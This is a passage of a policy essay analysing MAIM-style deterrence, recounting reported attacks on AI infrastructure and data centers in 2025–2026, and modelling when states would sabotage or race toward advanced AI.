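But distributed training does little to prevent the slow corruption that causes the longest delays. When the sites combine their changes, errors from one site can spread to every copy of the model. More sites also mean more staff, equipment and connections to protect. The draft rules by Thiergart and colleagues might prohibit distributed training. A developer may have to choose between guarding against intruders and against the loss of a site.

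Delaney says AI computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. He expects hardened underground data centers and distributed training to matter more if the United States decides to keep racing under attack.

### Better algorithms

Improved training methods also limit what an attacker can achieve by destroying chips, because they let a developer reach the same result with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that these improvements halve the computing power needed roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer that permanently lost 20 percent of its chips could make up for the loss in about two and a half months, and one that lost half could do so in eight months.

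The attack would still set the developer back, since it would have had the better methods even without the attack. But the attacker could not keep the developer from reaching a given level of capability for long unless it kept destroying chips faster than the methods improved. Stealing or copying the new methods would be easier than suppressing them, and would also help the attacker's own projects.

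Methods that need fewer chips would also give an attacker fewer targets. Barnett and Scher suggest that large pre-training runs, the first and usually longest stage of training, could be relatively easy to sabotage because they need so much equipment. If a developer could give an existing model a dangerous capability with a small amount of further training, rivals might not find out in time to interfere.

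## Has any state attacked a rival's AI infrastructure, and what do governments say?

No state is publicly confirmed to have sabotaged a rival's training run or broken into an AI developer to slow its work. But states attacked data centers in two wars in 2026, and in one of them Ukrainian drones hit buildings that housed three Russian supercomputers. The other known incidents involve floods of traffic, copying and spying.

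### How much the silence proves

The public hears about sabotage disguised as a fault only if engineers notice the damage and trace it to an intruder, and somebody then publishes the finding. The fast16 malware stayed out of public view for about two decades. A company that found sabotage might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors. Gekker and colleagues say that publicly disclosed attacks are only a fraction of the real number, particularly for targets as valuable as frontier AI systems.

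Suppose someone starts out believing there is a probability p that a state has sabotaged a frontier training run, and that such an act would become public with probability d. After hearing nothing, that person should lower the estimate to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If each of the three steps has an even chance of happening, d is 12.5 percent, and the lack of public reports lowers a starting estimate of 20 percent only to about 18 percent. For a missile strike on a frontier developer's main data center, d might be 95 percent, and the same lack of reports would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 1 percent. The public record is therefore good evidence that nobody has bombed a leading AI laboratory, but weak evidence against quiet tampering.

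It is not evidence that tampering has happened, either. American developers kept releasing stronger models throughout 2025 and 2026, so any secret campaign against them cannot have halted their progress for long.

### The attacks on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with a model that rivaled American ones and reportedly cost much less to build. On January 27 it said it was under large-scale attack and would limit new registrations to people with mainland Chinese phone numbers. The disruption lasted several days, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*.

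Most of the attacks were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it can no longer respond to real users. The Chinese security company XLab dated the first to January 3 or 4, as Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* reported. At least two botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers controlled by one operator, joined in on January 30. Attack commands rose more than a hundredfold in two days, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025).

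Chinese state television, quoting the security company QAX, blamed computers in the United States for attacks on DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025). QAX also reported that the attackers had moved on to guessing passwords to learn how DeepSeek works. The BBC could not verify the American origin, according to Saudi Gazette's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025). XLab traced other attacks to Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China itself, as Novyny.live's *China accuses US hackers of cyberattacks on DeepSeek* reported.

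The evidence does not establish that any state was responsible for the attack on DeepSeek, and DeepSeek itself did not name an attacker. An American network address shows where a computer is, but the person controlling it may be anywhere, and both criminals and governments use botnets.

Even if a state was behind the attacks on DeepSeek, they were a weak form of sabotage. A flood of traffic keeps customers out of a chatbot without changing the model behind it. The password guessing was potentially more serious because a stolen account might have given access to internal systems. But DeepSeek had already released its R1 model for anyone to download, so its training methods or unreleased work would have been more useful to an intruder than R1 itself.

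### Copying and espionage

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This requires access to the other model's public service but no break-in.

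Anthropic, which makes Claude, made similar accusations that month against seven Chinese laboratories. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators it linked to Alibaba. The exchanges peaked at nearly three million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies.

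These are one company's claims about its competitors, not about the Chinese state. Distillation could still shrink an American lead, but a company that trains on Claude's answers needs Claude to keep working.

Governments spy on AI developers. Experts in Gekker and colleagues' study consistently reported that foreign states were actively targeting American AI. In their 2024 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies also named AI as a priority target for foreign services. Some of this spying may be preparation for sabotage, but states would want the secrets anyway. Outsiders who learn of a break-in usually cannot tell whether it was meant to steal secrets or prepare for sabotage.

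### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

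AWS divides each region into at least three groups of data centers, called availability zones, which are far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. If one data center fails, others in its zone normally take over. The drones knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Uptime Institute, which rates data centers for reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the very largest. Kahn (2026) reported outages at banks and payment services. But Chan wrote that the disruption stayed mostly within the region, unlike earlier AWS software failures that spread around the world.

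Repairs took much longer than the attack's immediate effects suggested. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon immediately warned of a "prolonged" recovery. On April 30 Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In September AWS said it could not restore access to data held only at two of the damaged sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

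An AI developer that kept all its checkpoints at one of those two sites would have lost the whole training run. If it had kept a copy elsewhere, it would still have had to find another large cluster to resume training, whereas a bank can move to a few rented servers.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces, said it was attacking data centers that supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026), which reported a further strike on April 1. The IRGC also called that strike retaliation against "espionage" firms for the assassination of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Both explanations concern how Iran's enemies were using computers in the war, and the IRGC did not mention a race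 to build better AI in either.

The IRGC claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain center, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire there. In July the IRGC again claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). When the IRGC repeated such a claim, NDTV carried a report that neither Amazon nor the Bahraini authorities had commented. The IRGC has reasons to exaggerate during a war, so Amazon's own statements are better evidence of the damage.

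### Stargate and Sharif University

Iran came closer to threatening a frontier AI project in early April, when the IRGC released a video about Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI campus in Abu Dhabi involving OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several American technology firms. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes the threat of "complete and utter annihilation". The partners planned a one-gigawatt computing cluster and originally expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The IRGC had also named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia and Oracle, as "legitimate targets".

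Iran threatened to attack the campus if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. According to Help Net Security, Iran never carried out the threat. Outsiders cannot tell whether it affected American decisions. Iran was using the campus's value as leverage, whereas under MAIM a rival would threaten the campus to stop the work inside.

On April 6 an airstrike hit the computing center of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university's president called it a direct US-Israeli attack and said it destroyed servers and research data collected over decades. A professor at the university told the Associated Press that all its web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

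According to Iranian state media quoted in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), the computing center supported Iran's national AI platform. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside universities. Business Today's *Why Iran's Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) mentions reports that AI systems for defense research may have been the target. If those reports are right, the strike was a deliberate attack on a rival's AI capability. But nobody has confirmed them, and Iran was far from building the world's most advanced models.

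### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers

The closest recorded case to the destruction of a rival's AI hardware came in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones hit three data centers in Russia belonging to Yandex, the country's leading internet company. The buildings housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, according to Mint, and the strikes interrupted email, payments and navigation. Ukraine then hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

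Ukrainian drones also knocked out parts of Russia's largest data center, a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The campus is small by frontier standards. The Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic draws about 12 times as much power.

The Yandex strikes were retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's own data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine may have targeted the buildings partly for the AI chips inside, or only because so many Russians depended on the buildings.

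Whatever Ukraine's motive, the damage to Russian AI could outlast the interruption to email, because export restrictions make it hard for Russia to replace advanced chips. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) says the industry was already struggling to get enough chips and electricity. Russia was far behind in AI before the strikes, which weakens the claim that gives Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) its title. Mint is right to call the long-term effect uncertain.

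Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. These attacks show that states already at war will hit data centers openly. They are much weaker evidence about whether China or the United States would do so in peacetime, when a strike might start a war.

### What governments have declared

Iran has been the most explicit. According to NDTV, it maintains that any facility in the Middle East that the American military uses for strikes on Iran is a legitimate target. That rule would cover a cloud data center that processes military intelligence, but not a training run merely because the resulting model might be powerful. The IRGC's list of 18 companies goes further because it names firms rather than particular military uses. Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers before Ukraine hit Yandex.

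China's declared position is more general. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed obstructing other countries' AI development and disrupting the AI supply chain. It was mainly objecting to American export controls, but the wording would also rule out sabotage. The initiative also says that AI should always remain under human control, so Beijing officially recognizes at least some danger of losing it. That falls well short of endorsing MAIM's premise that one country's superintelligence would threaten every other country's survival, and it is compatible with the scepticism Delaney noted among influential people in China.

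Chinese state media have criticized particular incidents more sharply. They attributed the attacks on DeepSeek to American computers and later compared the strikes discussed in the CNAS report to terrorism. These statements show how Beijing wants to present an attack on Chinese AI, but not what China would do to an American project, since a government planning covert sabotage would also have reason to condemn it in public.

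American policy documents emphasize protection. A national security memorandum of October 2024, cited by Gekker and colleagues, made protecting American AI from foreign intelligence threats official policy and a "top-tier intelligence priority". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made leadership in AI a core goal and warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation. As Gekker and colleagues describe them, neither document says what the United States would do to a state that stole a model or wrecked a data center.

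The American government has made no clear commitment to defend privately owned AI systems, which some consider a significant gap. A foreign government might therefore reasonably conclude that it could attack one with acceptable consequences. No American office is in charge of extending existing deterrence policy to AI.

Gekker and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. A detailed and mostly classified policy would set out how American agencies should respond to different attacks, with sanctions and diplomatic penalties among the options. A shorter public statement would warn adversaries without committing the government to an exact response. The policy would also have to cover how the government should act when it knows who was responsible but cannot prove it publicly. American agencies usually identify the source of a major cyber operation, but they find it harder to convince others.

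Gekker and colleagues worry that even a well-written warning could invite the attacks it was meant to prevent. If the government publicly declared AI projects to be strategic assets, it would also be telling its adversaries that the projects are valuable and vulnerable.

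## How would a state decide when to strike?

A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project has to judge how dangerous the project is, usually from outside. Analysts can use satellite photographs of a data center and its substations, power lines and cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the site draws and roughly how many chips it runs. But the photographs don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even if analysts knew that a training run was under way, they wouldn't know how capable the finished model would be.

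AI programs are harder to monitor than nuclear forces, whose missiles other countries can count. In a volume with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that AI has no such visible indicators because progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. In their chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. An outsider could therefore watch a project closely and still mistake its purpose.

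### The observability problem

MAIM requires each state to notice a rival's bid for superintelligence in time to disrupt it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China are prone to fail at this. His examples include a false alarm, in which American officials learn that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service, and a missed threat, in which American spies overlook a powerful new model architecture in China.

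One problem is that states may watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centers are comparatively easy to track, but better algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning from less data can matter as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's cheaply built R1 model. He quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, which wrote that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and inferred that American intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research on the company. If so, R1 is an imperfect test of what spies can find out, because the agencies might have learned more if they had made DeepSeek a priority.

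Monitoring rival laboratories is difficult partly because one might make a breakthrough and put it to use before foreign intelligence agencies understood what had happened. There are also many laboratories to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen developing frontier models in the United States and several more in allied European countries. He thinks China has the easier task for now because Western laboratories have weak security, while leading Chinese firms work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. American analysts do get some help from Chinese companies that publish their models.

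Arnold also expects states to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced than they are. Any state that fears sabotage has a reason to do this, so evidence that a rival is far behind is weaker than it seems.

### Drawing a line through gradual progress

Even a government with a perfect view of a rival's project would have to decide how much progress was too much. AI systems might do a tenth of a laboratory's research one year, half the next and nearly all of it the year after, without an obvious point where ordinary work became a bid for dominance. If the government set the threshold early, it would be condemning work that its own companies were doing, but a late threshold might leave it no time to act.

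Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred threshold, intelligence recursion, is meant to exclude today's AI-assisted research. They say most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the prospect of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". A foreign intelligence agency therefore knows what to look for and has some reason to expect it.

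Recursion is easier to recognize than AGI because it describes how a laboratory works, which an informant could report. But a laboratory could stay within the limit by keeping a few employees to approve whatever its AI systems proposed. If those employees left, the laboratory's buildings and power use would look the same from outside, so only someone with access to its staff or internal records could detect the change.

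Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, would tie threats to safety and security standards agreed in advance. If a developer broke the standards, for example by removing human oversight from AI systems doing high-risk research, a coalition of states that followed them could threaten the developer in extreme cases. The coalition would first have to discover the violation, but it could then point to a well-defined rule, which Brundage says distinguishes this approach from a pre-emptive strike.

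A threshold is also useful only if rivals have time to respond once a project crosses it. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides are relying on forecasts. Some of the available time would also pass before a state could act. If a recursion took six months, spies needed two months to find it, and officials took another month to confirm the finding and agree on a response, half the time would be gone before the attack began.

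### Threats that need the transparency they are meant to win

If recursion turns out to be too late a threshold, Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on transparency to set earlier ones with a wider margin of safety. This makes their proposal somewhat circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to get inspections but would need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Without that information, it might sabotage a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone.

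Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states proceed in stages. States would begin with espionage and deliberately vague thresholds, then clarify them through continuing talks. If talks failed, they would use limited sabotage to show the rival that it had gone too far. Verified agreements would come later and allow more precise limits.

This could work if spies can see enough at the start. They probably can if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that security is lax at most laboratories. But a developer that reached RAND's highest security level would shut out foreign spies as well as saboteurs, which would make the early stages much harder.

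Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threshold can still deter, pointing out that laws often use loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain behavior. But a court decides what was reasonable after hearing both sides, whereas a state considering sabotage would judge its own case in secret. A vague threshold may worry a rival, but it does not help the saboteur's own officials, who must agree on what would justify an attack.

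### Weighing the benefit against the risk

Suppose those officials have a suspicious project in view and an operation ready. A simple rule is to strike if

q × r × L > C + e × W

The left side is the expected benefit, where q is the probability the officials assign to the project bringing disaster for their own country, r is the share of that risk that sabotage would remove, and L is the loss if the disaster happens. The right side is the expected loss from sabotage, where C is the cost of the operation itself, e is the chance that it leads to war, and W is the loss from the war.

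Suppose L is 100. If, on the same scale, the operation costs 1, a war would be a loss of 60, and the chance of war is 10 percent, the right side is 1 + 0.1 × 60, or 7. An operation that removed 30 percent of the risk would be worthwhile if q were above 7/30, or about 23 percent. If it removed only 10 percent, q would have to be above 70 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

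The next table shows how high q must be for different operations, with L, C and W unchanged.

| Chance that the operation leads to war | Removes 10% of the risk | Removes 30% of the risk | Removes 60% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 70% | 23% | 12% |
| 30% | Never worthwhile | 63% | 32% |
| 50% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 52% |

By this calculation, a government might reasonably try covert sabotage long before it considered bombing. A covert operation with a 1 percent chance of starting a war could be worthwhile at a q of 16 percent, even if it removed only 10 percent of the risk. A bombing raid that removed 60 percent of the risk but had a 50 percent chance of starting a war would require a q of 52 percent, or higher if the raid itself cost more than 1.

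It is easy to overestimate r, because delay alone doesn't remove any risk. If a developer loses two months and then finishes the same model, the attacker has gained only if it used that time well, perhaps to catch up, strengthen its defenses or negotiate. An attacker that feared loss of control would gain even less if another company soon built an equally dangerous system. A single cyber operation is likely to cause a delay of weeks or a few months, so r would often be low.

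### How much a warning sign is worth

The officials' estimate of q depends on intelligence that may be wrong. Suppose they initially see a 5 percent chance that a project will bring disaster. They then notice a warning sign, such as several leading researchers suddenly no longer publishing. Suppose this sign appears in 80 percent of dangerous projects but also in 20 percent of harmless ones.

Out of 1,000 such projects, 50 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would show the sign. So would 190 of the 950 harmless projects. The probability that a project with the sign is dangerous is therefore 40/230, or about 17 percent. That is more than three times the original estimate of 5 percent but still below the 23 percent needed to justify the operation.

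A second sign of the same quality would raise the estimate to about 46 percent, and a third to about 77 percent, but only if the signs were independent, which they often won't be. The national cloud service in Arnold's example could involve large chip purchases, new power lines and many new hires, so three alarming reports might have a single innocent explanation.

Concealment makes the sign less informative. If a rival's secrecy meant that the sign appeared in only 40 percent of dangerous projects, seeing it would raise the estimated probability that a project is dangerous from 5 percent to only about 10 percent. Not seeing it would lower the estimate to about 4 percent, compared with about 1 percent if the rival were less secretive.

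### Strike now or wait

The rule compares striking with doing nothing, but a government can also wait for better information. Suppose two independent signs have raised q to 46 percent, and an attack would remove 30 percent of the risk. The expected benefit is about 13.7 and the expected cost is 7, so the attack has a net value of about 6.7.

Now suppose that in three months the officials would know for certain whether the project was dangerous. If an attack would be just as effective then, they should wait. Waiting would be worth 10.5 on average, because there is a 46 percent chance that they would find the project dangerous and gain 23 by attacking it, and they would leave a harmless project alone. But if an attack in three months would remove less than about 22 percent of the risk, because the rival had strengthened its defenses or nearly finished its work, they would do better to strike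 at once.

A government therefore has more reason to wait if it expects AI to progress over years than if it expects a decisive breakthrough within weeks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND exercise gave the American government different advice depending on how much time they thought it had to respond to the development of an "AGI". Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Officials would normally check their intelligence during those procedures.

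Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear-armed state could eliminate another's AI program at an acceptable risk. But they compare the choice to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war, and think leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI systems are evidently going through an intelligence explosion. In the strike rule, such open evidence would raise q and shorten the time a state could wait.

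### What makes preventive attack more likely

Levy argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that leaders have a motive to attack a rival to stop it from becoming stronger when they believe their military power is declining relative to the rival's. He expects this motive to depend on how fast they think they are declining, how far behind they expect to fall, how likely a future war is and how likely they are to win. The motive does not always lead to war.

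Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of theory to AGI. They leave aside the technical question of whether AGI is coming and ask what it would mean for international stability if it did. RAND published the study under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four variables:

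- the nature of the expected shift in power
- the effectiveness of different preventive strategies
- the costs of those strategies
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is

*The shift in power.* Burdette and Demelash find that the danger of an attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its advantage. In his summary of the study, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that if AI spread slowly through the economy and armed forces, a state that had fallen behind would have time to catch up, so its leaders would have less reason to attack (*Import AI 430*, 2025). They would have more reason if AI improved itself and quickly changed the military balance.

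How well an attack would work and how expensive it would be depend partly on how the rival builds its AI. If AGI requires enormous computing clusters, an attack on a few sites may do serious damage. Burdette and Demelash say that dispersed, well-protected data centers with spare capacity would remove that opportunity and make an attack more expensive. The state would also have to consider retaliation. A government that feared destruction by a future AGI would gain nothing if its attack started a general war that destroyed it sooner.

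*The inevitability of conflict.* "Conflict" here includes both war and excessive demands that a rival might make once it became stronger. Leaders who expect war anyway can be much readier to attack on weak evidence, because in the strike rule they should count only the additional risk that an attack creates. If they think an attack would raise the chance of war from 8 percent to 10 percent, e is 2 percent, and the right side of the rule falls from 7 to 2.2. An operation that removed 30 percent of the risk would then be worthwhile at a q of about 7 percent. In the earlier example, a single warning sign raised q to 17 percent, which would be more than enough.

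Burdette and Demelash use three scenarios to examine how these pressures might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

A state with AGI might be more tempted to strike than a state that had fallen behind, partly because it would know how powerful AGI was. It might also be able to use AGI to find weaknesses in a rival's project or defend itself against retaliation. A state without AGI would have to guess how powerful it was, and would be attacking a stronger opponent. If this reasoning is right, American leaders who obtained AGI first might be more tempted to attack Chinese projects than Chinese leaders had been to attack American ones.

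MAIM's proponents mostly discuss states sabotaging a rival before it gains a monopoly. This is compatible with preventive war being unlikely if the sabotage is covert, because a hidden cyber operation usually costs less than a military attack and carries a lower risk of war. A low probability of preventive war is therefore weak evidence about how often states would try to hack one another's AI projects.

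### When the attacker cannot see clearly

Poor observability affects whether a state attacks as well as when. In "Known Unknowns", a 2014 article that Burdette and Demelash cite, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state can deter a rival from arming if it can see the rival's preparations clearly and war would harm it less than letting the rival arm. If it can't see them clearly, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret, and the state may attack on suspicion alone. The United States did this in 2003, when it invaded Iraq partly because of suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

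On this theory, AI is a dangerous case because the most important progress happens inside computers. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* describes a RAND study of possible responses to a rival's AGI, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation. The study finds that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

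Leaders may also doubt that an attack would solve their problem. Some historians and strategists have argued that Britain and France should have fought Germany in 1936, before it finished rearming. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders rejected such a war partly because they feared it would leave them just as insecure, in an unstable and illegitimate postwar order. The strike rule has no separate term for such an aftermath, but an American or Chinese government would have to consider the possibility.

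### Would faster progress or better information help?

The chapters in the volume by Kreps and colleagues differ on what would make an attack less likely. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the first state to develop AGI would not gain the kind of military advantage that could justify pre-emptive attacks. In the strike rule, q would then be lower, and perhaps L too.

Fearon's argument can restrain only leaders who believe it. Brundage warns that a state that thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Mueller's point about leaders' beliefs implies that such a state may attack because it fears a capability its rival will never have.

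Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that this period would be shorter and safer if AI developed faster and other states could follow its progress. Brundage disagrees. He thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors that hurry neglect safety and security, and governments have less time to deal with the resulting crises.

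Kreps assumes that governments could see published evaluations, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She acknowledges that a state sharing this information might be at a disadvantage if its rival kept quiet, and that China might prefer secrecy. Without that transparency, faster progress would give a worried government less time to investigate and no better information, which is close to the worst case under the strike rule.

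She also hopes that AGI itself could help leaders predict how a rival would react to a move and whether a crisis would escalate. Fearon is sceptical, because whether a war between the United States and China would turn nuclear depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe, and there would be no real cases to test the forecasts against. Even a government with excellent AI might therefore have little more than a guess for e, the chance that its attack would lead to war.

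Clark sees a related problem for people who advise governments about AI. Convincing leaders that AGI could decide the balance of power may make them more inclined to attack a rival's project, but saying little may leave them unprepared when such systems arrive. Clark notes that most people would immediately choose to inform the leaders, but he doesn't think that settles the matter.

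## Would the threat of sabotage stop a state from racing?

A government that wants to race for superintelligence must consider the chance that rivals will stop it. Let d be the chance that they disable its project in time, G the gain if the race succeeds, K the cost if rivals disable the project, and S the value of holding back. On average, racing is worth (1 − d) × G − d × K. That is better than holding back if

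d < (G − S) / (G + K)

With G at 100, S at 20 and K at 10, the threshold is 80/110, or about 73 percent. The government would race unless it thought rivals had at least a 73 percent chance of stopping it. These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold would change a great deal with different ones.

| Situation | G | S | K | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 10 | 73% |
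| Rivals also punish a racer they have stopped | 100 | 20 | 100 | 40% |
| Winning is worth much less | 40 | 20 | 10 | 40% |
| Holding back is as bad as being sabotaged | 100 | −10 | 10 | 100% |
| Holding back means domination by a rival | 100 | −50 | 10 | No chance is high enough |
| The same, with punishment | 100 | −50 | 100 | 75% |

Punishment enters only through K, because a state that had already won a decisive strategic advantage would be too strong to punish.

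*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article on MAIM, argued that states expecting sabotage "may be deterred from pursuing unilateral power altogether". Barnett and Scher also thought the threat alone might lead countries to police their own AI work, but they were very unsure how likely or stable such an arrangement would be. Under the racer's rule, the arrangement requires a high d and a tolerable outcome for the state that holds back.

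### How likely would sabotage have to look?

To stop a project, rivals have to notice it in time, decide to attack and do enough damage. The value of d is the product of the chances of these three steps, so if the three are equally likely, each must have a chance of about 90 percent for d to reach 73 percent. At 70 percent each, d is only 34 percent, too low to deter even the racer in the table who faces heavy punishment. Rivals may well miss a dangerous project, and a single cyber operation would probably delay one by weeks or a few months.

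A racing state's rivals may also decide not to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation can deter saboteurs too. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they doubted the sabotage would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

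These objections apply more strongly to missile strikes than to hacking. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or rewards. The threat of retaliation is weak against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. A government racing to build AI could therefore probably deter a missile strike more easily than a quiet intrusion, though the intrusion would do less damage.

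Suppose a rival has a 90 percent chance of noticing the project. If the rival is then 90 percent likely to try covert sabotage, which has a 20 percent chance of stopping the project, d is 16 percent. If it is only 15 percent likely to bomb the project, but bombing has an 80 percent chance of success, d is 11 percent. Neither comes close to deterring the racer. A long covert campaign would do better. Six independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, would raise the chance of stopping the project from 20 to 74 percent, and d to about 60 percent. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because the developer would strengthen its defenses after discovering one of them.

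Rivals might also run out of time to attack. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent an attack. A state that expects to get there quickly can therefore discount threats that rivals would need months to carry out.

### MIRI's seven conditions

David Abecassis of MIRI tested MAIM against a checklist drawn from research on military deterrence. For a threat to work, he argues, seven things must be true:

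1. A state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can tell when someone crosses it.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It has the means to carry out the threat.
5. It is willing to carry out the threat despite the cost to itself.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side could gain.
7. The other side takes costs and benefits into account.

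Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is that it lacks a clear red line that outsiders can monitor. But his conclusion that sabotage "only likely delays, not denies" is just as damaging to MAIM.

Deterrence by denial works best when the state being deterred thinks it has no chance of success. A country can sometimes achieve this in conventional war, for example by arming an ally well enough to defeat an invasion. But a state that hopes to dominate the world through AI, or fears that someone else will, has little reason to stop racing just because sabotage would delay it by a few months.

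In the racer's rule, a delay counts toward d only if it makes the state lose the race. A two-month delay may matter little to a state seven months ahead but make a state one month ahead lose. The threat of delay is therefore most effective in a close race, which is a problem for MAIM because rivals have most to fear from a state with a long lead.

Rivals could strengthen the threat by extending it to things outside the AI project. In the table, this change raises K from 10 to 100 and lowers the threshold from 73 to 40 percent. Abecassis accepts that such punishment might make the threat strong enough, but he warns that it would replace a relatively stable kind of deterrence with a much more dangerous one. Rivals would also have to persuade the racer that they would accept the losses of a wider conflict.

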